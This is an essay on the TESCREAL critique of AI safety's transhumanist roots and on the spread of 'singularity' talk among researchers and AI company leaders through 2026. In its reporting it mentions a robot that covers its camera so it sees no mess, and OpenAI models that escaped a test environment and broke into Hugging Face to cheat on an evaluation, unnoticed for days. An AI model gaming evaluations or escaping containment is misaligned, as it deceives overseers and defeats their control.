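The critics' most damaging example was a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list as a student in London. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur.

Bostrom published the old email on 9 January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message "disgusting", said that it did not represent his views, then or now, and said that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. But he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, which he described as outside his expertise. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" while supporting wide parental choice over genetic screening and some kinds of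 enhancement. Those two answers would have done little to reassure a reader who already suspected a link between transhumanism and eugenics.

The University of Oxford told the student newspaper Cherwell that it was investigating, and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". Bostrom later added the outcome to his apology, quoting a passage in which the investigators told him in August 2023 that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

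The press treated Bostrom's email as a story about his field. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* introduced him through his work on superintelligent AI and mentioned that he had listed dysgenic pressures as a threat. Torres's first article for a Truthdig series on eugenics collected what Torres considered the most shocking statements from the wider community. The email also upset people within that community. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, posted on effective altruism's main web forum, said that its writer found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard and did not plan to take part in long ones.

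The email is good evidence about Bostrom in 1996 and about what a member could post on that list, but much weaker evidence about AI safety researchers in 2023, most of whom had never posted there.

### Replies to the acronym

James Hughes, a transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They objected that the acronym treats separate and partly incompatible philosophies as one movement. They also wanted to defend a left-wing tradition of hope about technology, which in their view the acronym hides by associating such hopes with billionaires. They were still making the case two years after the term appeared, discussing the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and the alternatives to it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*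 (2025).

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, conceded more to the critics, agreeing that outsiders benefit from a name for the assumptions that opponents in the AI debate share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely decide it. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on little but both believe in elections. A medieval peasant might need a term like "liberal democracy" to make sense of the two parties. But Brennan objected that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the TESCREAL ideas as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

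Torres's answer was that the optimists and the pessimists want the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly in how likely they think general AI is to kill everyone. That may be a fair description of their hopes, but someone trying to decide whether AI is dangerous needs to know how likely it is to kill everyone, and the two groups disagree about that.

The people involved divide differently on policy. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Torres's CV lists an August 2022 *Washington Post* article headlined "One Potential Side Effect of AI? Human Extinction". Torres, one of the two people who did most to turn the transhumanist lineage into an argument against AI safety, had therefore publicly taken AI risk seriously less than a year before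 the acronym TESCREAL appeared.

Scholars with no obvious stake in transhumanism raised a similar concern. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about general AI, warned that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

### When an origin counts as evidence

An argument's origins cannot refute it if people can check it for themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that covers its camera so that it sees no mess. An engineer can build a simple version of this robot, and it will behave the same way no matter who thought of the experiment, even if it was a eugenicist.

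Gebru and Torres's best argument also doesn't depend on the transhumanist lineage. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is for. This is at least partly right, because engineers can test a general system for particular failures but cannot try every use that people will find for it. Many AI safety researchers would agree, since they too want guarantees about how a system will behave in untested conditions.

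The critics' own arguments could also be unfairly dismissed because of their origins. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of secular religion to Christian and left-wing debates of the early and mid twentieth century. Even if that history is correct, it has no bearing on whether engineers can test a general system.

Forecasts are different, because nobody can check a forecast for 2045 until then. A reader has to rely partly on the forecasters, so it matters if they learned their assumptions from one another. Suppose that n people make estimates that are equally accurate on average, and that ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

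n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.9, so twenty people who met on the same mailing lists and read the same blogs could provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasters. The 0.5 is invented, and nobody has measured the real correlation, but shared origins are a good reason to suspect that it is high. Yudkowsky's early dates are also a reason for caution. In 1999 he hoped to finish a self-improving AI by 2010, and Globaia reports that he once expected the singularity in 2025.

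This is a reason to look for forecasts from people outside the transhumanist movement, not to assume that the danger is zero. Machine learning researchers, most of whom never belonged to the Extropians, typically put the danger well above zero in AI Impacts' surveys. They also share assumptions, and may have an interest in believing that their work is safe.

Priorities depend on values as well as facts. Torres attacks a longtermist calculation that begins with an estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible future people. If an action lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰, it saves 10¹⁸ lives on average, about 770 million times the 1.3 billion people who Torres says live in severe poverty today. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation counts people who may never exist, most of them digital, as equal to people who are alive, and it uses a probability far too small for anyone to estimate. It is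 reasonable to ask who chose these premises and whose interests they left out. A community with a record of ranking people by intelligence deserves extra scrutiny when it decides whose problems to address first.

People who reject that calculation still have a reason to work on AI risk. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion living people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, without counting future people. Brennan similarly argues that people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever either group thinks of longtermism. But the 1 per cent is still a forecast, so the discount for shared assumptions applies to it.

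The history matters most when people must rely on testimony. A founder who says that his company must build general AI so that somebody responsible builds it first asks outsiders to trust motives and plans they cannot inspect. Gebru described a cycle in which people became alarmed about DeepMind and founded OpenAI, and others became dissatisfied with OpenAI and founded Anthropic. The Singularity Institute had begun with a similar plan to build a superhuman mind before something worse happened. That record justifies doubt about the next such promise, but the doubt rests on what these people did with AI and would be equally justified if Huxley had never been interested in eugenics.

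One part of the lineage bears directly on the argument for AI risk. The critics connect the idea of superintelligence with a fixation on IQ. If intelligence is really a collection of unrelated skills, an intelligence explosion is harder to imagine. But a machine that outdid people at planning, persuasion and research would be dangerous even without a high score on any single scale of intelligence, and researchers can test each of those skills separately.

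### Who was persuaded

The acronym spread quickly outside machine learning. By the middle of 2023, according to the last article in Truthdig's series, the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had used or investigated the term, and Andreessen, one of the people it was used to disparage, had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

Some people who repeated the argument made it cruder. Morris's newsletter article *What is TESCREALism* described talk of existential risk from AI as substantially funded by Thiel. Thiel was the Singularity Institute's most important early donor, but Musk, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz later became major funders of work on AI risk.

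The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, brought a related critique to general readers in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He criticised Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the longtermists and the billionaires who want to settle space. Becker relied less than Gebru and Torres did on the ancestry of these ideas, and more on whether the promised technologies could work. Readers can check his arguments about the physics of Mars colonies or Kurzweil's exponential trends, but those arguments don't settle whether people could control a highly capable machine.

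Scholars in ethics and the humanities kept the acronym in use. Torres's CV lists 29 talks, panels and guest lectures from 2023 to 2025. The hosts include UNESCO, a British government centre for data ethics, a business school and several humanities institutes, but no machine learning conference. The list is selective, so Torres may have spoken at one. The CV also lists forthcoming entries on "TESCREAL" in an Oxford research encyclopedia and, for 2026, in a glossary of climate and technology terms. In the encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres claims that the race to build general AI "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia", which is a bolder causal claim than the paper's caveats would suggest.

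The critics may have had trouble reaching computer scientists even when they tried. One speaker on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* said that even interdisciplinary computing venues pressure authors not to be too critical of their own community. If so, a lack of critical papers at machine learning conferences would be poor evidence that researchers disagree with the critics.

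The direct evidence about machine learning researchers concerns only a few people, including Gebru herself. She reported that Kyunghyun Cho, an influential researcher in language processing and deep learning, had blamed ideologies such as effective altruism for the talk of doom, but this account is second-hand. She also wished more of his colleagues would speak up, which suggests that few had.

The critics have trouble accounting for Hinton and Bengio. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet Gebru placed neither in the original bundle. She suggested that Bengio had changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, and wondered whether scientists wanted to feel important. That might explain why he first considered the question, but it gives no reason to think his answer is wrong.

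No survey seems to have asked machine learning researchers whether they had heard of TESCREAL or thought less of AI safety because of its history. In AI Impacts' surveys, the mean estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment barely changed between 2022, before Bostrom published his email, and autumn 2023, after the acronym had spread. By December 2024, eight months after the TESCREAL paper came out, it had risen slightly. If the lineage argument reduced researchers' concern, the effect was too small to show up in these averages, or rapid AI progress in the same years hid it.

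## Company leaders adopt the word as leading researchers voice concern, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio, like Russell, were hard to dismiss as outsiders, and both now said that people might lose control of AI.

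### What changed their minds

Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. In interviews that spring he said the largest language models, which his work had made possible, had about a trillion connections, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion. Because the models still knew far more than any one person, he thought their learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Ten thousand copies of a model could also each study something different and pool what they learned by copying numbers, while people have to explain things to one another. He added that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals would learn that more control helps with almost any of them.

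Hinton had held part of this view for years. In 2015 Hinton told *The New Yorker*, for its profile of Bostrom, that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. By 2023 he had changed his mind, mainly about the date.

Bengio gave his reasons in a series of blog posts. In the first, that May, he hypothesised that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, and that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon do better because it has more memory, speed and bandwidth. He argued that such a system could do catastrophic harm if its goals left out human welfare. In August he explained why he had taken so long to worry. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November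 2022, led him to shorten his estimate to between five and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He has also said that wanting to feel good about his own research made the danger easier to ignore.

Neither argument depends on Kurzweil's curves, and neither man blamed the word "singularity" for his delay. Their accounts support two of the rival explanations for researchers' doubts, long timelines and career concerns. But both had signed the 2015 open letter, so the label evidently hadn't kept them away from the subject, and their accounts can't show whether it deterred colleagues who never engaged with it.

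On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its Statement on AI Risk. The statement, a single sentence of 22 words, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It does not mention the singularity, Kurzweil, or how or when extinction might happen.

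The 2015 letter left out both the singularity label and the alarming claim about extinction. The 2023 statement left out only the label, and hundreds of researchers signed it, so many of them could accept talk of extinction when it came without futurism. No one knows whether they would have signed the same sentence if it had come from a Singularity Institute. LeCun did not sign. He wrote on Twitter that AI researchers mostly reacted to such "prophecies of doom" by "face palming", using religious language for a statement that contained none.

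The concern later spread well beyond a few well-known researchers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could keep up. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said they needed governments because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

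### Good's loop in a technical paper

Hinton and Bengio also co-wrote a paper on the intelligence explosion with 20 others, including Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Olson (2026) reported on the paper for Axios on 28 September 2026, in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

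In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They credit the idea to Good and Alan Turing, and mention neither the singularity nor Kurzweil.

They start with the size of the workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 5 × 10⁵ on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. If models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, one company could have the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

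Whether that many researchers would set off an explosion depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β how fast the remaining discoveries get harder. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so:

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

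Each doubling of quality comes faster than the last if λ is larger than β, and more slowly if λ is smaller. Averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If doubling initially takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

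The exponent in the second equation is 1.39. Moravec had shown that a curve with any exponent above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date, which in this model is about 19 months after the start and two months after the tenfold speed-up. The model therefore has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, unlike Kurzweil's own curve. Chan and colleagues accept that the result is impossible in practice, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

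Kurzweil assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, which more or less guaranteed his conclusion. Chan and colleagues make an important improvement on his argument by treating that relationship as something to measure, but their measurements are poor. An explosion requires their ratio r = λ/β to exceed 1, and in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval for r extends well below 1. If the gap between λ and β were half as large as they assume, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, a shortage of computing power could prevent the explosion.

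Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible but uncertain. They warn that it could bring new dangers faster than society can adapt, leave people unable to oversee AI, and give one company or state overwhelming power. They want governments to make companies report how much of their research is done by AI, and to consider limits on how fast a system's capabilities may increase.

Horvitz had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and his co-author Sheila McIlraith had been a member. Seventeen years later, they helped produce the kind of technical work on an intelligence explosion that some panel members had asked for. This doesn't necessarily mean they now expect one, since someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could sign such a paper. The paper also draws on people who have worked on AI risk for years, such as Tom Davidson of Forethought, so it isn't wholly independent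 of the older movement.

### Altman's gentle singularity

While researchers were writing about an intelligence explosion, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, revived "singularity", the word that Bostrom and MIRI had given up. In his June 2025 blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". So far, he wrote, it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

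Altman used all three of the old meanings. He used the event horizon, which was Kurzweil's comparison and the name Yudkowsky gave to Vinge's school. He described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which is Good's loop, although Shivam notes that Altman distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without people. He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is Kurzweil's view. Yudkowsky complained about this mixture in 2007, and Altman's version has the fault he identified, because Altman placed himself beyond the point where nobody can see the future and then predicted what AI would do in 2026 and 2027.

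In 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten years later he was mostly reassuring, though he still wanted to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Altman's statements annoyed people for opposite reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes AI risk very seriously, wrote in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". A columnist in Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) thought many of Altman's statements were closer to sales pitches than to serious thought, and that even the sincere ones could read like "a teenager's first sci-fi novel". In *Past the event horizon?* (2025), Kahn took Altman's claim about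 self-improvement seriously and argued that new research supported it, while noting that people had hotly debated it on social media.

### "We are in the Singularity"

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he defined as a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). He was speaking on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, who had co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, and he predicted an age of abundance in which Tesla's humanoid robot would be "the most important product ever". The next month, he saw the beginning of the singularity in a social network where AI agents talk to one another (Ma, 2026). By March, the electric vehicle publication Electrek (2026) was comparing such claims with Tesla's falling sales and Musk's earlier prediction that general AI would arrive by 2025.

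In May, Hassabis said more cautiously that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported the remark alongside his decision to hand over the daily running of DeepMind and concentrate on the future of general AI. He had spoken at the Singularity Summit 16 years earlier, so he was not using the word just because it had become fashionable.

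Altman went further in July, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Musk had posted much the same thing on X days before. In the podcast interview, Altman also recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed the singularity over lunch "in a very not-serious way", even though they were trying to build general AI (*What is the AI singularity?*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

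Not every company head adopted the word. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". Shivam lists Huang among those who invoked the singularity, but quotes him saying only that general AI had effectively arrived.

Academics mostly said that Altman was wrong. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* reprints Stuart Russell's reply, "No, and nor does Altman". Russell pointed out that Altman himself expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thought that today's systems learn too little from experience. He said that working with one was like having a brilliant recruit for whom it was "always their first day at the job". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in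 Johannesburg, agreed that self-improvement was the right test but did not agree that AI had passed it. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) made the similar point that AI could not yet make itself smarter. Two of the university's academics, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, denied that people and machines are moving up a single scale of intelligence.

A few agreed with Altman, at least in part. Yaniv Romano of the Technion in Israel told The Jerusalem Post (*Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?*, 2026) that the singularity might have come, because AI could now solve mathematical problems that people can't. This is a fourth or fifth meaning of the word, and it is easier to satisfy than Good's.

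In their replies, Russell, Bostrom and Rosman treated Altman's statement as a claim that evidence could settle. By contrast, Michael I. Jordan said in 2014 that he would find believers in the singularity entertaining, as he does science fiction. But journalists chose whom to ask, and Russell and Bostrom had been writing about AI risk for over a decade, so they do not represent the typical machine learning researcher well.

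The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was the rudest of the critics and the most useful for distinguishing the singularity from AI risk. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the company heads had defined the term, tried several definitions, including Good's, and found that AI met none of them. But in the same post he wrote that superintelligence could one day be out of our control unless work on AI safety improves dramatically.

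The Hugging Face break-in shows why it helps to keep the two separate. Much of the argument in July was about whether it proved that the singularity had begun. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said it did not, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Marcus said that people could still switch such systems off. Both were right, but TechCentral added that OpenAI took days to realize that its own models had broken in, so for about a week nobody knew to shut them down. Chan and colleagues cited the same incident, without mentioning the singularity, as an example of AI systems getting around the measures meant to contain them.

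### Amodei's advice about tone

Amodei's approach was nearly the opposite of Altman's. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do, and began by explaining why he usually avoided the subject. He wrote that people who discuss radical futures often adopt an excessively "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, which leads others to take their claims less seriously. He disliked it when company leaders spoke like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and thought it dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms. He preferred "powerful AI" to "AGI", and used "the Singularity" only for a view he rejected, that AI would transform the world within seconds or days.

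In January 2026 he made the same criticism of people who warn about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers, he wrote that some of the least sensible voices had risen to prominence in 2023 and 2024 and had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He believed this had helped provoke a political backlash against concern about AI risk.

Amodei, a machine learning researcher who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is describing the label effect here. His account is stronger evidence than Muehlhauser's story about an unnamed researcher, because Amodei had worked for years among the people he was describing. But he was describing how he thought other people react, and he offered no measurements. The public could instead have lost interest after 2024 because no catastrophe had happened, whatever words people had used to predict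 one.

Amodei gave up more of the vocabulary than of the ideas. In his 2024 essay he suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, that people might live to 150, and that many people now alive could perhaps live as long as they liked. Kurzweil has promised much the same for decades. Fisher and Severini suspected that people had dropped the movement's language but kept its assumptions, and the essay could be an example.

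In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, Good's loop, was starting to happen across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman, who had welcomed the singularity seven weeks earlier, agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

### A word for governments

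The US government adopted Bostrom's term. On 29 September 2026, the day after Axios reported on the intelligence explosion paper, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

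A decade earlier, Ng had used "superintelligence" as a punchline. Now Nvidia was willing to sign an accord with the word in its title, although Huang thought talk of the singularity was made up. When Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that same week, Beijing's statement more cautiously called it an AI dialogue. The accord's promises would make sense with either term, since an auditor can check a company's controls without believing that superintelligence is coming.

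### Kurzweil's date among the forecasts

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of people and machines by 2045. The 2029 date no longer looks extreme. The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users when the first general AI system will arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, asked a panel of experts a similar question in spring 2026. AI Impacts' survey is a third source for comparison.

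| Forecast | Even odds by | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 2029 (his prediction) | AI matches human intelligence |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job |

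The 18-year gap between the Metaculus and expert panel dates is only partly a disagreement, because the dates are for different events. The Metaculus date is for a system that can pass exams and has robotic skill. The panel's system needs no robotic skill, but it has to beat very good professionals at every desk job, which is much harder than passing exams.

The panel is also more doubtful than its 2050 date suggests. Its median member gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that this happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about half of that, or 40 per cent. However, the institute has said that recent results on AI tests suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

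Some forecasters now predict much earlier dates than Kurzweil does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a small research group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better than his reasons for it. He expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain, but today's systems learned mostly from text. His forecast of computing power was also too high. The formula he fitted in 2001 gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for late 2022. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale that October for $1,599, managed about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in standard arithmetic, nearly 200 times less than the formula gives. In the lower-precision arithmetic that suits AI, it managed about 20 times less. Kurzweil was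 right that cheaper computing would be important to AI, since it made deep learning possible. But if human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will be weak evidence for his law of accelerating returns.

### Fringe, hype or neither

In 2012 the Singularity Institute's supporters worried that the word "singularity" made people think of cranks, but by 2026 it was more likely to make them think of a company with something to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' claims about imminent human-level AI as marketing spin, and Marcus and Electrek saw Musk's and Altman's remarks about the singularity the same way. None of the academics who responded to Altman accused him of escapism or of belonging to a cult, the charges Zorpette and Horgan had made against earlier believers. The word's association with science fiction survived mainly among journalists.

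The word sometimes signalled little more than a topic. In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* gathered the opinions of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers as "Views on the Singularity", and named Altman and Kurzweil side by side in the headline.

The suspicion of hype could still harm AI safety. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some people called the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt. A company that warns that its product is dangerously capable is also promoting it, so people who have learned to doubt the promotion may doubt the warning too. Kurzweil's optimism had never caused this particular problem because he was not reporting accidents.

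But hype doesn't explain everything the company leaders did. Axios reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found a company that aims to accelerate, and eventually automate, machine learning research. They presumably think Good's loop can work, since they gave up their jobs at Google to build it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was more exact than its chief executive, Altman. In July Altman said that we were in the singularity. In September Pachocki signed a paper stating that the gains from automated AI research had "not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems were probably getting close.
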